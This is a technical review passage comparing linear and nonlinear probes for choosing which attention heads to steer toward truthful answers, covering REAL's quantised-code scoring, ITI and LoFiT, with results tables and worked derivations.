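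Labels of this form occur in practice. Lee and Kondor define a policy mismatch as either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, which is an exclusive-or of harmfulness and refusal. With one score for each factor, a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.906, and using the product of the two scores raised this to 0.976. The gain was 7 points rather than 20, so even when a label is an exclusive-or by definition, how much a curved classifier helps depends a good deal on the data.

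### Factual correctness

Language models do contain curved representations. Besides the days of the week, Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions and for the elements of the periodic table. But the label a researcher cares about can be linearly separable even when the feature lies on a curve, so we need to compare linear and nonlinear probes directly.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) ran a curved classifier on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered quiz questions, and the researchers checked the answers against a reference. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and recorded the residual stream at that word. The label was positive for "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one.

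To remove surface cues, the training set contained all four combinations equally often, so neither the answer's length and style nor the added word helped predict the label on its own. But this design also makes the label an exclusive-or of correctness and the added word, which favours a nonlinear probe.

Their network had hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units. They compared it with logistic regression, the mean-difference vector $v$ and the corrected vector $\Sigma^{-1}v$. They trained all the probes on TriviaQA questions and tested whether the probes also worked on HaluEval and PopQA, whose questions concern less familiar subjects. Each cell gives the network's AUC, then the best linear probe's.

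| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.633 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.671 | 0.573 / 0.672 |

The network won in eight of the nine comparisons, by 5 to 10 points on TriviaQA and by 1 to 9 points on the new datasets. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the mean-difference vector beat the network by 10 points. That result is hard to interpret because the same vector had barely beaten chance on TriviaQA, with a validation AUC of 0.541.

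The linear probes' AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA suggest that the models had already partly computed whether the added word fitted the answer. If an activation were simply the sum of one part that depended on correctness and another that depended on the word, no linear probe could beat chance. Both classes contain equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and of the two words, so their average activations would be the same. The network may have detected more of what the models had computed, or it may have combined correctness and the added word itself. Bhandari and colleagues do not settle which.

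Bhandari and colleagues also tested another explanation, which Jungseob Lee, Jaehyung Seo and Heuiseok Lim proposed earlier in 2026. Lee and colleagues argued that the signal for false answers is just a shift in the average, and that nonlinear probes appear to do better mainly because researchers estimate the linear probe's covariance matrix badly. Increasing the training set for Llama from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million raised the corrected vector's AUC from 0.557 to 0.610, which closed 41 percent of its gap to the network. For Qwen, the same change closed 25 percent of the gap. Stabilising the covariance estimate further changed the AUC by at most 0.010, so estimation error does not explain the rest of the gap.

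The same problem may affect NL-ITI. If Hoscilowicz and colleagues trained each probe on about 800 examples, they had 6.25 per dimension, close to the roughly 6.5 in the smaller Llama training set. Part of the network's advantage could then come from a poorly estimated linear probe, although the network had no more training data. ITI's 4,734 training pairs give about 37 examples per dimension, so the problem should be much smaller there.

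Bhandari and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that truth becomes more linearly separable as models grow, so a curved classifier may help less in models with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Studies in which the curve added little

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that fail to notice contradictions. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" to almost every logic problem, so it was right when the conclusion followed and wrong when it contradicted the premise. They trained a linear probe on early-layer activations to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The probe was wrong on 0.75 percent of early-layer activations but on 86.1 percent of late-layer ones. A network with 128 hidden units, which they describe as trained on late layers, was wrong on 83.4 percent. They took this as ruling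 out a curved encoding.

The error rates don't support that conclusion. A two-class probe that is wrong 83.4 percent of the time becomes right 83.4 percent of the time if we swap its two answers, so its output still distinguishes the classes. A probe trained on late layers and tested on similar examples should not do worse than chance. The result suggests that the test data differed systematically from the training data for the network, as it did for the linear probe. If so, the network's curved boundary prevented almost none of the errors caused by that difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much it would help a probe trained and tested on the same layer.

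A model may also make a nonlinear feature linear before using it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to report whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd, which amounts to a long chain of exclusive-ors. In recurrent models and in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, linear probes did poorly in the early layers and almost perfectly in the last. High accuracy in the last layer makes sense because the final step from activations to output scores is linear, so a model that answers correctly must have the answer in linear form by then. Attention heads come before that step, where low linear accuracy could mean either that the model has not yet computed the answer or that it stores the answer in another form.

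Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, provide the evidence closest to the question of ranking. They gave models descriptions of someone turning left or right several times in a room and asked which object was in view at the end. In most layers, linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99 percent accuracy. The probes did much worse at recovering the person's absolute orientation, which requires adding up the turns and discarding full circles.

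In preliminary experiments, network probes raised the accuracy for all the models without changing their order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, still scored higher than Llama 2 7B, and its accuracy still rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. Yang and colleagues therefore used linear probes for the main study.

However, comparing two models, or the early and late layers of one model, is a much coarser test than ranking 1,024 heads, many of which have nearly equal scores. Nonlinear probes could easily change the order of those heads and still show the broad pattern that Yang and colleagues observed.

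## The REAL method, which scores heads with a learned discrete code

REAL scores each head with a larger nonlinear classifier than the small networks and quadratics described so far. It converts a head's activation into a short sequence of integers, then compares how likely that sequence is among true answers and among false ones. Zhan and colleagues designed it because they doubted that a linear probe could isolate the behaviour-related part of an activation. Steering the heads that REAL selects raises truthfulness scores more than steering the heads ITI selects, but it's much less clear that curved structure in the activations is the reason.

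### Turning an activation into a code

The conversion uses a vector-quantised autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder compresses the activation instead of expanding it. A vector quantisation step between the encoder and decoder rounds each compressed vector to the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook.

For a head that outputs 128 numbers, the steps are:

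1. A one-layer encoder maps the activation at the last token to 64 numbers.
2. The method cuts these into eight units of eight numbers each, written $z_1, \dots, z_8$.
3. It compares each unit with the 32 code vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{32}$ in the codebook and records the index of the nearest one:

$$\kappa_u = \arg\min_{k}\ \lVert z_u - c_k\rVert^2.$$

4. The decoder rebuilds the 128 numbers from the eight chosen code vectors.

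If the nearest code vectors for one activation have the indices 3, 17, 17, 5, 30, 8, 1 and 22, that sequence is the activation's code. The index 17 can occur twice because all eight units share one codebook. There are $32^8$ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion.

Zhan and colleagues call the pieces "semantic units" and intend some to capture the behaviour and others to capture everything else. Training does not assign units to these roles, so this separation may not happen.

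### The training losses

Let $z$ be the encoder's 64 numbers and $\hat z$ the same numbers after rounding to code vectors. The basic loss for one activation $h$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{VQ}} = \lVert h - D(\hat z)\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - \hat z\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[\hat z]\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\mathrm{sg}$ means "stop gradient", an instruction to treat the quantity in brackets as a constant during training. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other two both measure the distance between the encoder's output and the code vectors, but one moves the code vectors towards the output and the other moves the output towards the code vectors. With $\beta = 0.25$, the pull on the encoder is a quarter as strong. If a unit consisted of the single number 0.9 and its nearest code were 0.5, the gradients would push the code up by an amount proportional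 to 0.8 and the encoder's output down by an amount proportional to 0.2.

Rounding makes training harder because a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the nearest code vector the same, so the reconstruction error gives the encoder no gradient. Quantised autoencoders usually handle this by passing the gradient from $\hat z$ to $z$ as if the rounding had not happened.

So far the training ignores the labels. They enter through a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the codes of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels:

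$$L_{\mathrm{SC}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j}{\tau}.$$

$P(i)$ contains the other examples that share example $i$'s label, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has two true and two false answers, and one true answer has similarity 2 with the other true answer and 0 with each false one. The fraction inside the logarithm is then $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or about 0.79, and that answer's loss is 0.24. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10.

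The full objective is $L_{\mathrm{VQ}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{SC}}$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.001. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with ITI's steering strength.)

### Scoring and steering a head

After training the autoencoder, Zhan and colleagues fit two small recurrent networks to its codes, one on true answers and one on false answers. Each network predicts every index from the ones before it, so it assigns a probability to the whole sequence:

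$$p_{\pm}(\kappa_{1:8}) = \prod_{u=1}^{8} p_{\pm}(\kappa_u \mid \kappa_{1:u-1}).$$

The score of an example is the log-likelihood ratio, $r = \log p_+ - \log p_-$. For the code above, suppose the two networks assign the same probability to every index except the third and the sixth. The network for true answers assigns 0.30 to the third index and 0.10 to the sixth, while the network for false answers assigns 0.06 and 0.05. The whole code is then $5 \times 2 = 10$ times as likely among true answers as among false ones, and $r = \log 10 \approx 2.3$.

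A head's relevance score $s$ is the AUC of $r$ on validation examples. REAL ranks the heads by $s$, keeps the top 48 and steers them with mean-difference vectors, as ITI does. It also pushes each head in proportion to its score:

$$\hat h_t = h_t + \frac{s}{s_{\max}}\,\epsilon\,v.$$

REAL can find structure that logistic regression misses. On the exclusive-or head constructed earlier, logistic regression is right half the time. Suppose REAL treats each coordinate of that head as its own unit and has two code vectors, at −1 and 1. True answers then have the codes (1, 1) and (2, 2), and false ones have (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each index is equally common in both classes, but once the first index is known, the second determines the label, so the two sequence networks can separate the classes with an AUC of 1.

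REAL's flexibility requires more than 40,000 parameters per head, compared with 129 for logistic regression. In each half of the data, Zhan and colleagues trained on 326 questions with about 2,360 labelled answers in total. Computing the AUC on held-out answers guards against simple overfitting, but a classifier this large could still learn to judge truth from the words that a head carries. They ran no control task with random labels, so the method's selectivity is unknown.

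The scoring rule also changed between versions of the paper. *DEAL*, the version posted in June 2025 (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a single sequence network trained only on positive examples and uses its likelihood as the score. A ratio is the better choice, because the positive network gives a high likelihood to a code that is common in both classes, even though that code doesn't help predict the label. However, both versions report identical steered scores for all seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

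### Results with mean-difference vectors

The table shows MC1 on TruthfulQA, in percent. The last two columns give REAL's relative gain over ITI and over the unsteered model.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | REAL | Gain over ITI (%) | Gain over unsteered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 | 25.0 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 | 19.4 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 | 12.7 | 29.6 |
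| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 | 48.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 | 81.5 | 10.5 |

REAL beat both alternatives on all seven models. Its scores varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points between random seeds, and the limited number of questions adds a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the consistency across models is more convincing than the result for any single model.

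The headline gain of 81.5 percent is misleading as a measure of REAL's benefit. ITI had cut Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 40.21 to 24.48, not far above random guessing, and REAL's 44.43 is only 4.2 points better than leaving the model alone. The largest improvements over the unsteered model, 8 to 12 points, are on the three oldest 7-billion-parameter models. (The paper's abstract gives the average gain over ITI as 20 percent. The seven gains in the table average 30 percent and have a median of 19.4.)

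For free-form answers, Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as a judge. They instructed it to grade informativeness strictly, so a correct but bare "No, that's false" counted as uninformative.

| Model | Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Unsteered | 33.27 | 5.27 | 1.75 |
| | ITI | 54.59 | 6.23 | 3.40 |
| | REAL | 77.64 | 27.55 | 21.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Unsteered | 76.12 | 22.65 | 17.24 |
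| | ITI | 57.48 | 25.79 | 14.82 |
| | REAL | 80.60 | 39.84 | 32.11 |

On Llama, REAL more than doubled the share of truthful answers. On Qwen, truthfulness rose by only 4.5 points, and most of the improvement in the product came from more detailed answers. When asked what happened to Paul McCartney on 9 November 1966, Qwen steered by ITI invented a car accident with broken legs, whereas Qwen steered by REAL declined to comment. Qwen still made errors under REAL, such as asserting that tin foil does not conduct when asked about wearing a tin-foil hat.

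The selected heads were also useful outside TruthfulQA. Zhan and colleagues reused them, without further tuning, on MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts, and CLUTRR, whose questions ask about family relationships in short stories. For Llama 2 7B Chat, exact-match accuracy on MQuAKE was 20.95 percent without steering, 30.40 percent with ITI and 36.40 percent with REAL. On CLUTRR, it was 38.00, 47.00 and 51.33 percent, respectively. ITI's heads also transferred, and its gain over no steering was more than half of REAL's on both benchmarks.

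### Results with trained steering vectors

The benefit nearly disappears when the steering vectors are learned. LoFiT, which learns both which heads to steer and the vectors from the model's output, reaches an MC1 of 58.14 percent on Llama 2 7B. Using REAL's heads instead raises this to 59.61 percent. On the three models Zhan and colleagues tested, this change improved the two multiple-choice scores by a relative 2 to 4 percent, which for MC1 is 1.3 to 1.5 points.

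A good vector may make the choice of heads less important. For Llama 2 7B, when REAL chooses the heads, replacing mean-difference vectors with trained ones adds about 20 points, compared with the 6.4 points that REAL adds to ITI. This is uncertain because the comparison replaces LoFiT's own selection with REAL's and doesn't test how trained vectors would perform on heads ranked by logistic regression.

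### Grouped-query attention as an explanation for ITI's failure

ITI lowered MC1 on four of the seven models. Zhan and colleagues write that its failure on Qwen and Llama 3.1 is "likely due to grouped-query attention", but they don't test this.

In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer in groups of four, and Qwen2.5 7B has 28 in groups of seven. For head $i$ in group $g$, the output is

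$$h_t^{(i)} = \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}^{(i)}\,v_s^{(g)}.$$

The attention weights $a^{(i)}$ still differ between heads, so each head has its own output vector for ITI to act on. For example, the ITI implementation in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* reads and shifts the input to the output matrix $W_O$. This input contains one vector per head in both grouped-query and standard attention.

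Sharing could still affect the ranking. Heads in one group average the same values, so their outputs may be similar, and near-copies may fill the top 48 places. But REAL scores the same outputs and adds the same kind of vector, and it improved all three models that have grouped-query attention. The explanation would therefore need a reason why sharing harms logistic regression but not REAL.

Other results also count against grouped-query attention as the explanation. ITI worked well on LLaMA 3.1 8B in tests by Torop and colleagues, although that model uses grouped-query attention. It did not help Llama 2 13B Chat, which uses standard attention, in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Where ITI lowered scores, the drop was less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 but 8.8 and 15.7 points for the Qwen models, which suggests a problem with Qwen or with the settings used for it.

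The steering strength is one possible explanation for Qwen's drop. On Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI's score falls from 35.15 percent to 21.93 percent when the strength rises from 10 to 30, so an unsuitable strength can cause a drop as large as Qwen's. Zhan and colleagues don't report results for Qwen at different strengths. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which steered whole layers, found that Qwen and Mistral generally needed higher strengths than LLaMA. That finding may not apply here, because it used absolute strengths, while ITI scales its push to each head's variation. If it did apply, it would suggest that ITI pushed Qwen too weakly, which should have left the score roughly unchanged.

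A ranking can also fail because linear separation is too easy. In tests on Qwen3-8B, hundreds of heads tied for first place. Cai and colleagues steered 48 selected heads to make the model end its replies in a fixed way, but it did so in none of the test cases. They suggest using harder probing examples and choosing heads by the measured effect of intervening on them. Such ties are less likely on TruthfulQA, where even good heads misclassify some examples, but the Qwen3-8B result shows that poor steering on a newer model isn't evidence that its features are linearly inseparable.

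### How much comes from the choice of heads

REAL differs from ITI in which heads it steers and how strongly it steers each one. Zhan and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes on Llama 2 7B Chat by also steering REAL's 48 heads with equal strength. The table gives MC1 in percent.

| Strength $\epsilon$ | ITI heads | REAL heads, equal strength | REAL heads, weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
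| 1 | 30.49 | 35.86 | 32.51 |
| 5 | 34.53 | 34.17 | 35.56 |
| 10 | 35.15 | 35.27 | 36.07 |
| 15 | 32.08 | 36.20 | 36.97 |
| 20 | 26.09 | 38.14 | 42.84 |
| 25 | 23.52 | 36.12 | 40.64 |
| 30 | 21.93 | 33.09 | 35.62 |

At each method's best steering strength, ITI scores 35.15, REAL's heads with equal strength score 38.14, and the weighted version scores 42.84. The choice of heads accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.7-point gain, and the weighting for 4.7. When steered with equal strength, the two sets of heads perform about equally well at strengths of 5 and 10. ITI's heads fall behind mainly under stronger steering, so part of REAL's advantage is that its heads tolerate it better.

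The 4.7 points for weighting are probably an overestimate. Every head with an AUC above 0.5 has a weight between 0.5 and 1, so weighting weakens some of the pushes by less than half. At a strength of 1, this appears to lower the score by 3.4 points, even though raising the equal strength from 1 to 5 changes the score by only 1.7 points. Some of these differences must be noise. In a second experiment, which varied the number of heads, the score with 48 heads was 36.97 percent with weighting and 36.88 percent with equal strength.

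That second experiment gives better evidence for REAL's choice of heads.

| Heads steered | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 48 | 100 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 27.25 | 27.25 | 31.44 | 30.70 | 33.90 | 32.80 | 25.18 | 17.82 |
| REAL, equal strength | 30.88 | 35.66 | 37.62 | 39.82 | 39.82 | 36.88 | 29.07 | 17.82 |
| REAL, weighted | 30.88 | 34.93 | 37.38 | 39.70 | 40.68 | 36.97 | 35.62 | 31.38 |

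At equal steering strength, REAL's heads scored higher than those with the most accurate linear probes at all twelve sizes tested from 1 to 200 heads, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Both rankings give a score of 17.82 when all 1,024 heads are steered, because the selection is then the same. Steering REAL's top two heads raised the score by 7.1 points over the unsteered model, while steering the two heads with the most accurate probes slightly lowered it.

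Weighting makes less than a point of difference when the method steers up to 48 heads. It helps a great deal when the method steers too many, probably because it weakens the steering overall. Even a useless head, with an AUC of 0.5, still receives at least half the full strength.

### Whether linear inseparability explains the gain

REAL therefore seems to choose better heads for steering, at least on this model. To attribute the improvement to linear inseparability, we would also need to know that a linear probe does poorly on the heads REAL adds because of the geometry of their activations.

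Zhan and colleagues point to the small overlap between the two top-48 lists for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Two random lists would share about three of that model's 784 heads, so a small overlap means the rankings differ strongly. But two noisy rankings of the same property would also differ, and even two runs of ITI on LLaMA-7B produced different top heads. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two REAL rankings, or two linear ones, computed from different halves of the data. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is also the model on which ITI did worst, so it may not be typical.

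None of the baselines ranks heads with an ordinary nonlinear classifier. The comparison includes ITI, LoFiT and several methods that change decoding or learn better steering vectors, but not NL-ITI, which scores each head with a small neural network. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the discrete code matters. On Llama 2 7B Chat, REAL added 4.2 points to ITI's MC1, and NL-ITI's network probe alone had added 4.4. Because the prompts and baseline scores differed, the similar gains are only weak evidence that a far simpler classifier may do as well.

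REAL also ranks heads by AUC instead of accuracy. Ranking heads by the AUC of logistic regression and steering the top 48 would show how much this change contributes, but Zhan and colleagues did not run that test.

The paper's most direct evidence about geometry is a pair of plots for head 22 in layer 11, the highest-scoring head of Llama 2 7B. In a t-SNE plot of the original activations, true and false answers are mixed together. After encoding and quantisation, they form clearly separate groups. For the lowest-scoring head, the classes are mixed both before and after.

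A mixed t-SNE plot can't show that two classes are linearly inseparable. t-SNE places examples in two dimensions so that those close together in the original space stay close. It doesn't use the labels, and it depends on overall distance, which a single informative direction may hardly affect. Suppose a head has one coordinate equal to 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and 127 unrelated coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A hyperplane separates the classes perfectly. But the unrelated coordinates add 254 on average to the squared distance between two examples, with a standard deviation of about 32, while having different labels adds only 4. An example's nearest neighbours will include almost as many from the other class as from its own, and the plot will look mixed.

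The separated plot doesn't establish linear inseparability either, because the contrastive loss trained the codes to separate by label. The lowest-scoring head received the same training and remained mixed, so the best head probably does contain more information about truth. But a plot that used the output of logistic regression as one axis might also have separated the best head's classes. The linear probe's accuracy on that head is missing. An accuracy near 50 percent alongside a high AUC for REAL would be strong evidence for inseparability, whereas a high accuracy would make the head an example of successful linear probing.

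As with NL-ITI, the gains from mean-difference steering can't come from heads whose information a linear probe can't detect at all, because those heads have no useful mean-difference vector. A linear probe could still be underrating the heads that REAL adds.

### Scoring layers instead of heads

Zhan and colleagues also applied REAL to whole layers of Llama 3 8B, to choose which layers to steer so that the model answers from a supplied text or from memory. They steered seven layers, using vectors from sparse autoencoders. On one dataset, NQSwap, an earlier method that steered four layers had an exact-match accuracy of 47.51 percent for answers based on memory and 77.69 percent for answers based on the text. REAL raised these to 49.33 and 80.17 percent. Its seven layers include all four of the earlier ones, so the gain might come from steering more layers rather than from locating better ones.

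Layer 20's scores have an AUC of 0.148. Reversing their sign would give an AUC of 0.852, so the low value doesn't mean the layer lacks information. With 759 or 819 validation examples, depending on the dataset, chance can't plausibly produce a value so far from 0.5 if the classes are roughly balanced. A log-likelihood ratio fitted to similar training data shouldn't rank validation examples in reverse, so something probably went wrong in fitting the sequence networks or in matching the training and validation data.

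Reversing the score would move layer 20 only to tenth place, so the fault did not affect which seven layers they steered. But it could affect a ranking of heads if a score with the wrong sign put an informative head at the bottom.

Other layers also have odd values. The first three have an AUC of exactly 0.5, as happens when every example receives the same score. The autoencoder may have assigned them all the same code. The AUC also drops from 0.888 at layer 6 to 0.556 at layer 7, and from 0.994 at layer 16 to 0.723 at layer 17. These drops are surprising if the activations come from the residual stream, as their size of 4,096 suggests, because each layer only adds to what the stream already contains. A low REAL score may therefore mean that training failed, so it is as ambiguous as a low linear accuracy.

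A layer's score does predict, to some extent, how strongly steering that layer affects behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Zhan and colleagues steered the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked layers in both directions on four behaviours. For survival instinct, steering the top layers moved the average probability of the matching answer between 0.322 and 0.618, while steering the bottom layers moved it between 0.355 and 0.490. The top layers also had the larger effect on the other three behaviours. The tests used only 50 to 54 examples each and did not compare these results with a layer ranking from linear probes.

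### Sensitivity to settings, and cost

The number of units strongly affects the results. On Qwen2.5 7B, cutting the encoder's output into eight units gave an MC1 of 45.59 percent. With four or sixteen units, the score was about 36 percent, below the unsteered model's 39.53. The pattern was the same on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 42.11 percent with eight units, 34.28 with four, 31.82 with sixteen and 38.56 without steering. On that model, using four or sixteen units also did worse than ITI.

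The weight of the contrastive loss also has to be set precisely. On Llama 2 7B, the *DEAL* version scores 39.29 percent on MC1 with a weight of 0.001 but 30.48 percent with a weight of 0.01, which is below ITI's score. The scores at the default settings match those in the main results, so the researchers must have compared settings on the same test questions. If they also used that comparison to choose the defaults, the main results are somewhat too favourable to REAL.

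Zhan and colleagues conclude that REAL needs less data than ITI, but their figures support this for only one of the two models. On Llama 3.1, halving the training data lowered ITI's score by 8.4 points and REAL's by 1.4. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered ITI's score by 3.6 points and REAL's by 5.3. On both models, REAL trained on half the data still scored higher than ITI trained on all of it.

Training one head takes about 50 seconds and 758 megabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100. A model with 1,024 heads would therefore take about 14 hours if the heads were trained one after another, although an 80-gigabyte card has room to train many at once. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that preparing ITI took about 3 minutes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and about 70 minutes on Qwen3.5-9B, mainly because the latter's recurrent layers ran on slow code. Qwen3.5-9B mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention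 and has only 128 candidate heads, so REAL would need less than two hours at 50 seconds per head. Both methods do this computation before deployment, and steering with REAL's fixed vectors takes no more computation at run time than ITI does.

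## LoFiT, which chooses heads by training on the model's output

The rankings described so far, including REAL's, score a head by how well a classifier can predict a label from its activation. LoFiT, short for localised fine-tuning, scores heads by training the model instead, without a classifier. In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained a rescaling of every head's output and then chose the heads that were rescaled most. This score therefore depends on how a head affects the model's answers, but in a controlled comparison the chosen heads were only slightly better than those with the most accurate linear probes.

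### Two rounds of training

In the first round, each head $i$ has a scaling vector $A_i$ with one number for each coordinate of its activation. As the model runs, each coordinate is multiplied by one plus its scaling number:

$$\hat h_t = (1 + A_i)\odot h_t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The model's own weights stay frozen. The scaling numbers start close to zero, and training adjusts them to minimise

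$$L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert A_i\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the model gives the right answers. The second term sums the absolute values of all the scaling numbers, which pushes the ones that help little towards zero. A head's score is the length of its scaling vector, $\lVert A_i\rVert$, and LoFiT keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores.

The second round discards the scaling vectors and trains an offset $v_i$ for each chosen head on the same examples:

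$$\hat h_t = h_t + v_i.$$

This is the same operation as in ITI, except that the vector comes from training instead of class averages.

For most tasks, $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to raise the probability of a true answer relative to a false one.

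### Why the score doesn't require linear separability

When the scaling numbers are zero, the loss changes with the $j$th number of a head's scaling vector at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{task}}}{\partial A_j} = \sum_t h_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{task}}}{\partial \hat h_{t,j}}.$$

The last factor measures how the coordinate affects the loss through the later layers. If those layers don't use the coordinate, the factor is zero and the loss gives no gradient for rescaling it, even if a probe could predict the label from it perfectly.

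Conversely, a head can rank highly even when no hyperplane separates its classes. This could happen with the exclusive-or head constructed earlier if later layers multiply its two coordinates and use the product as the score for answering "true". Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.5 then changes the scores from ±1 to ±1.5, which lowers the average log loss from 0.31 to 0.20. Training would therefore rescale this head, although logistic regression learns nothing from it.

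The second round could not lower the loss by adding an offset to the same head. An offset $(v_1, v_2)$ changes the product to $(h_1+v_1)(h_2+v_2)$, but the score in favour of the correct answer, averaged over the four activations, is still 1. Because the log loss is convex, spreading the scores around that average can only raise the loss. LoFiT can therefore select a head for which its final intervention is useless.

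The score also depends on the coordinates used for a head's output. A change of coordinates can leave the model's behaviour the same but still affect what rescaling individual coordinates can do, so it could change the ranking of heads.

A long scaling vector may mean that the task needs less of a head's output. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) distinguishes heads that help from heads that interfere by training a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each head in two fits, with regularisation that favours high values in one and low values in the other. A head helps with the task if its multiplier stays high in both fits, interferes if it stays low in both, and is irrelevant if it follows the regularisation.

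### The same training on different heads

To test the selection step, Yin and colleagues chose heads by different methods and then trained offsets on them in the same way. They used about 3 percent of each model's heads (16 in Gemma 7B, 32 in Llama 2 7B and 48 in Llama 2 13B). The tasks were TruthfulQA, the family-relationship questions of CLUTRR, and a version of MQuAKE that asks the model to imagine a changed fact and reason from it. The table gives MC1 for TruthfulQA and exact-match accuracy for the other two, in percent. "Trained offsets" means training an offset for every head and keeping the heads with the longest offsets.

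| Task | Model | Random | Trained offsets | Linear probe | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 7B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 46.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| MQuAKE | Gemma 7B | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 71.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 67.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| CLUTRR | Gemma 7B | 86.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
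| | Llama 2 7B | 88.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | | 69.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

LoFiT's heads scored higher than the linear-probe heads in eight of the nine cases, and their average lead across all nine was 1.5 points. The linear-probe heads scored higher on MQuAKE with Llama 2 7B, and came within 0.2 points on MQuAKE with Gemma and on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 13B. Because the number of questions is limited, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so most of the individual comparisons are inconclusive. If the nine comparisons were independent and the methods equally good, LoFiT would win at least eight about 2 percent of the time. The comparisons share models and tasks, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than that figure implies, but LoFiT's heads are probably a little better.

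On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen by the linear ranking beat random heads by an average of 4.6 points, about four-fifths of LoFiT's advantage. On CLUTRR, they did worse than random heads in all three models, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. LoFiT's heads beat random ones by only 0.5 points there, so performance on CLUTRR may not depend much on which heads are trained.

Training on the output is not enough to rank heads well. Choosing heads by their trained offsets did only half a point better than choosing at random, and much worse than random on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 13B. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling may overfit less because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already produces, whereas an offset can add something new.

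### Why the spread is narrow

Without any intervention, the average score on the same nine combinations is 38.5 percent. Training offsets on random heads raises it to 69.4 percent, and choosing the heads with LoFiT adds only another 4 points. The vectors matter far more than the choice of heads. Heads chosen by a linear probe also average only 47.6 percent with mean-difference vectors, as in standard ITI, but 71.9 percent with trained offsets.

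This is partly because an offset $v$ adds the same vector, $W_O v$, to the residual stream whatever the head computes. The choice of head determines only the layer where the offset enters and the directions in the stream that it can reach (at most 128 dimensions for a Llama head). Training can apparently find a useful offset for many heads, so a head may do well in this comparison even if the model doesn't use the head's ordinary output for the task.

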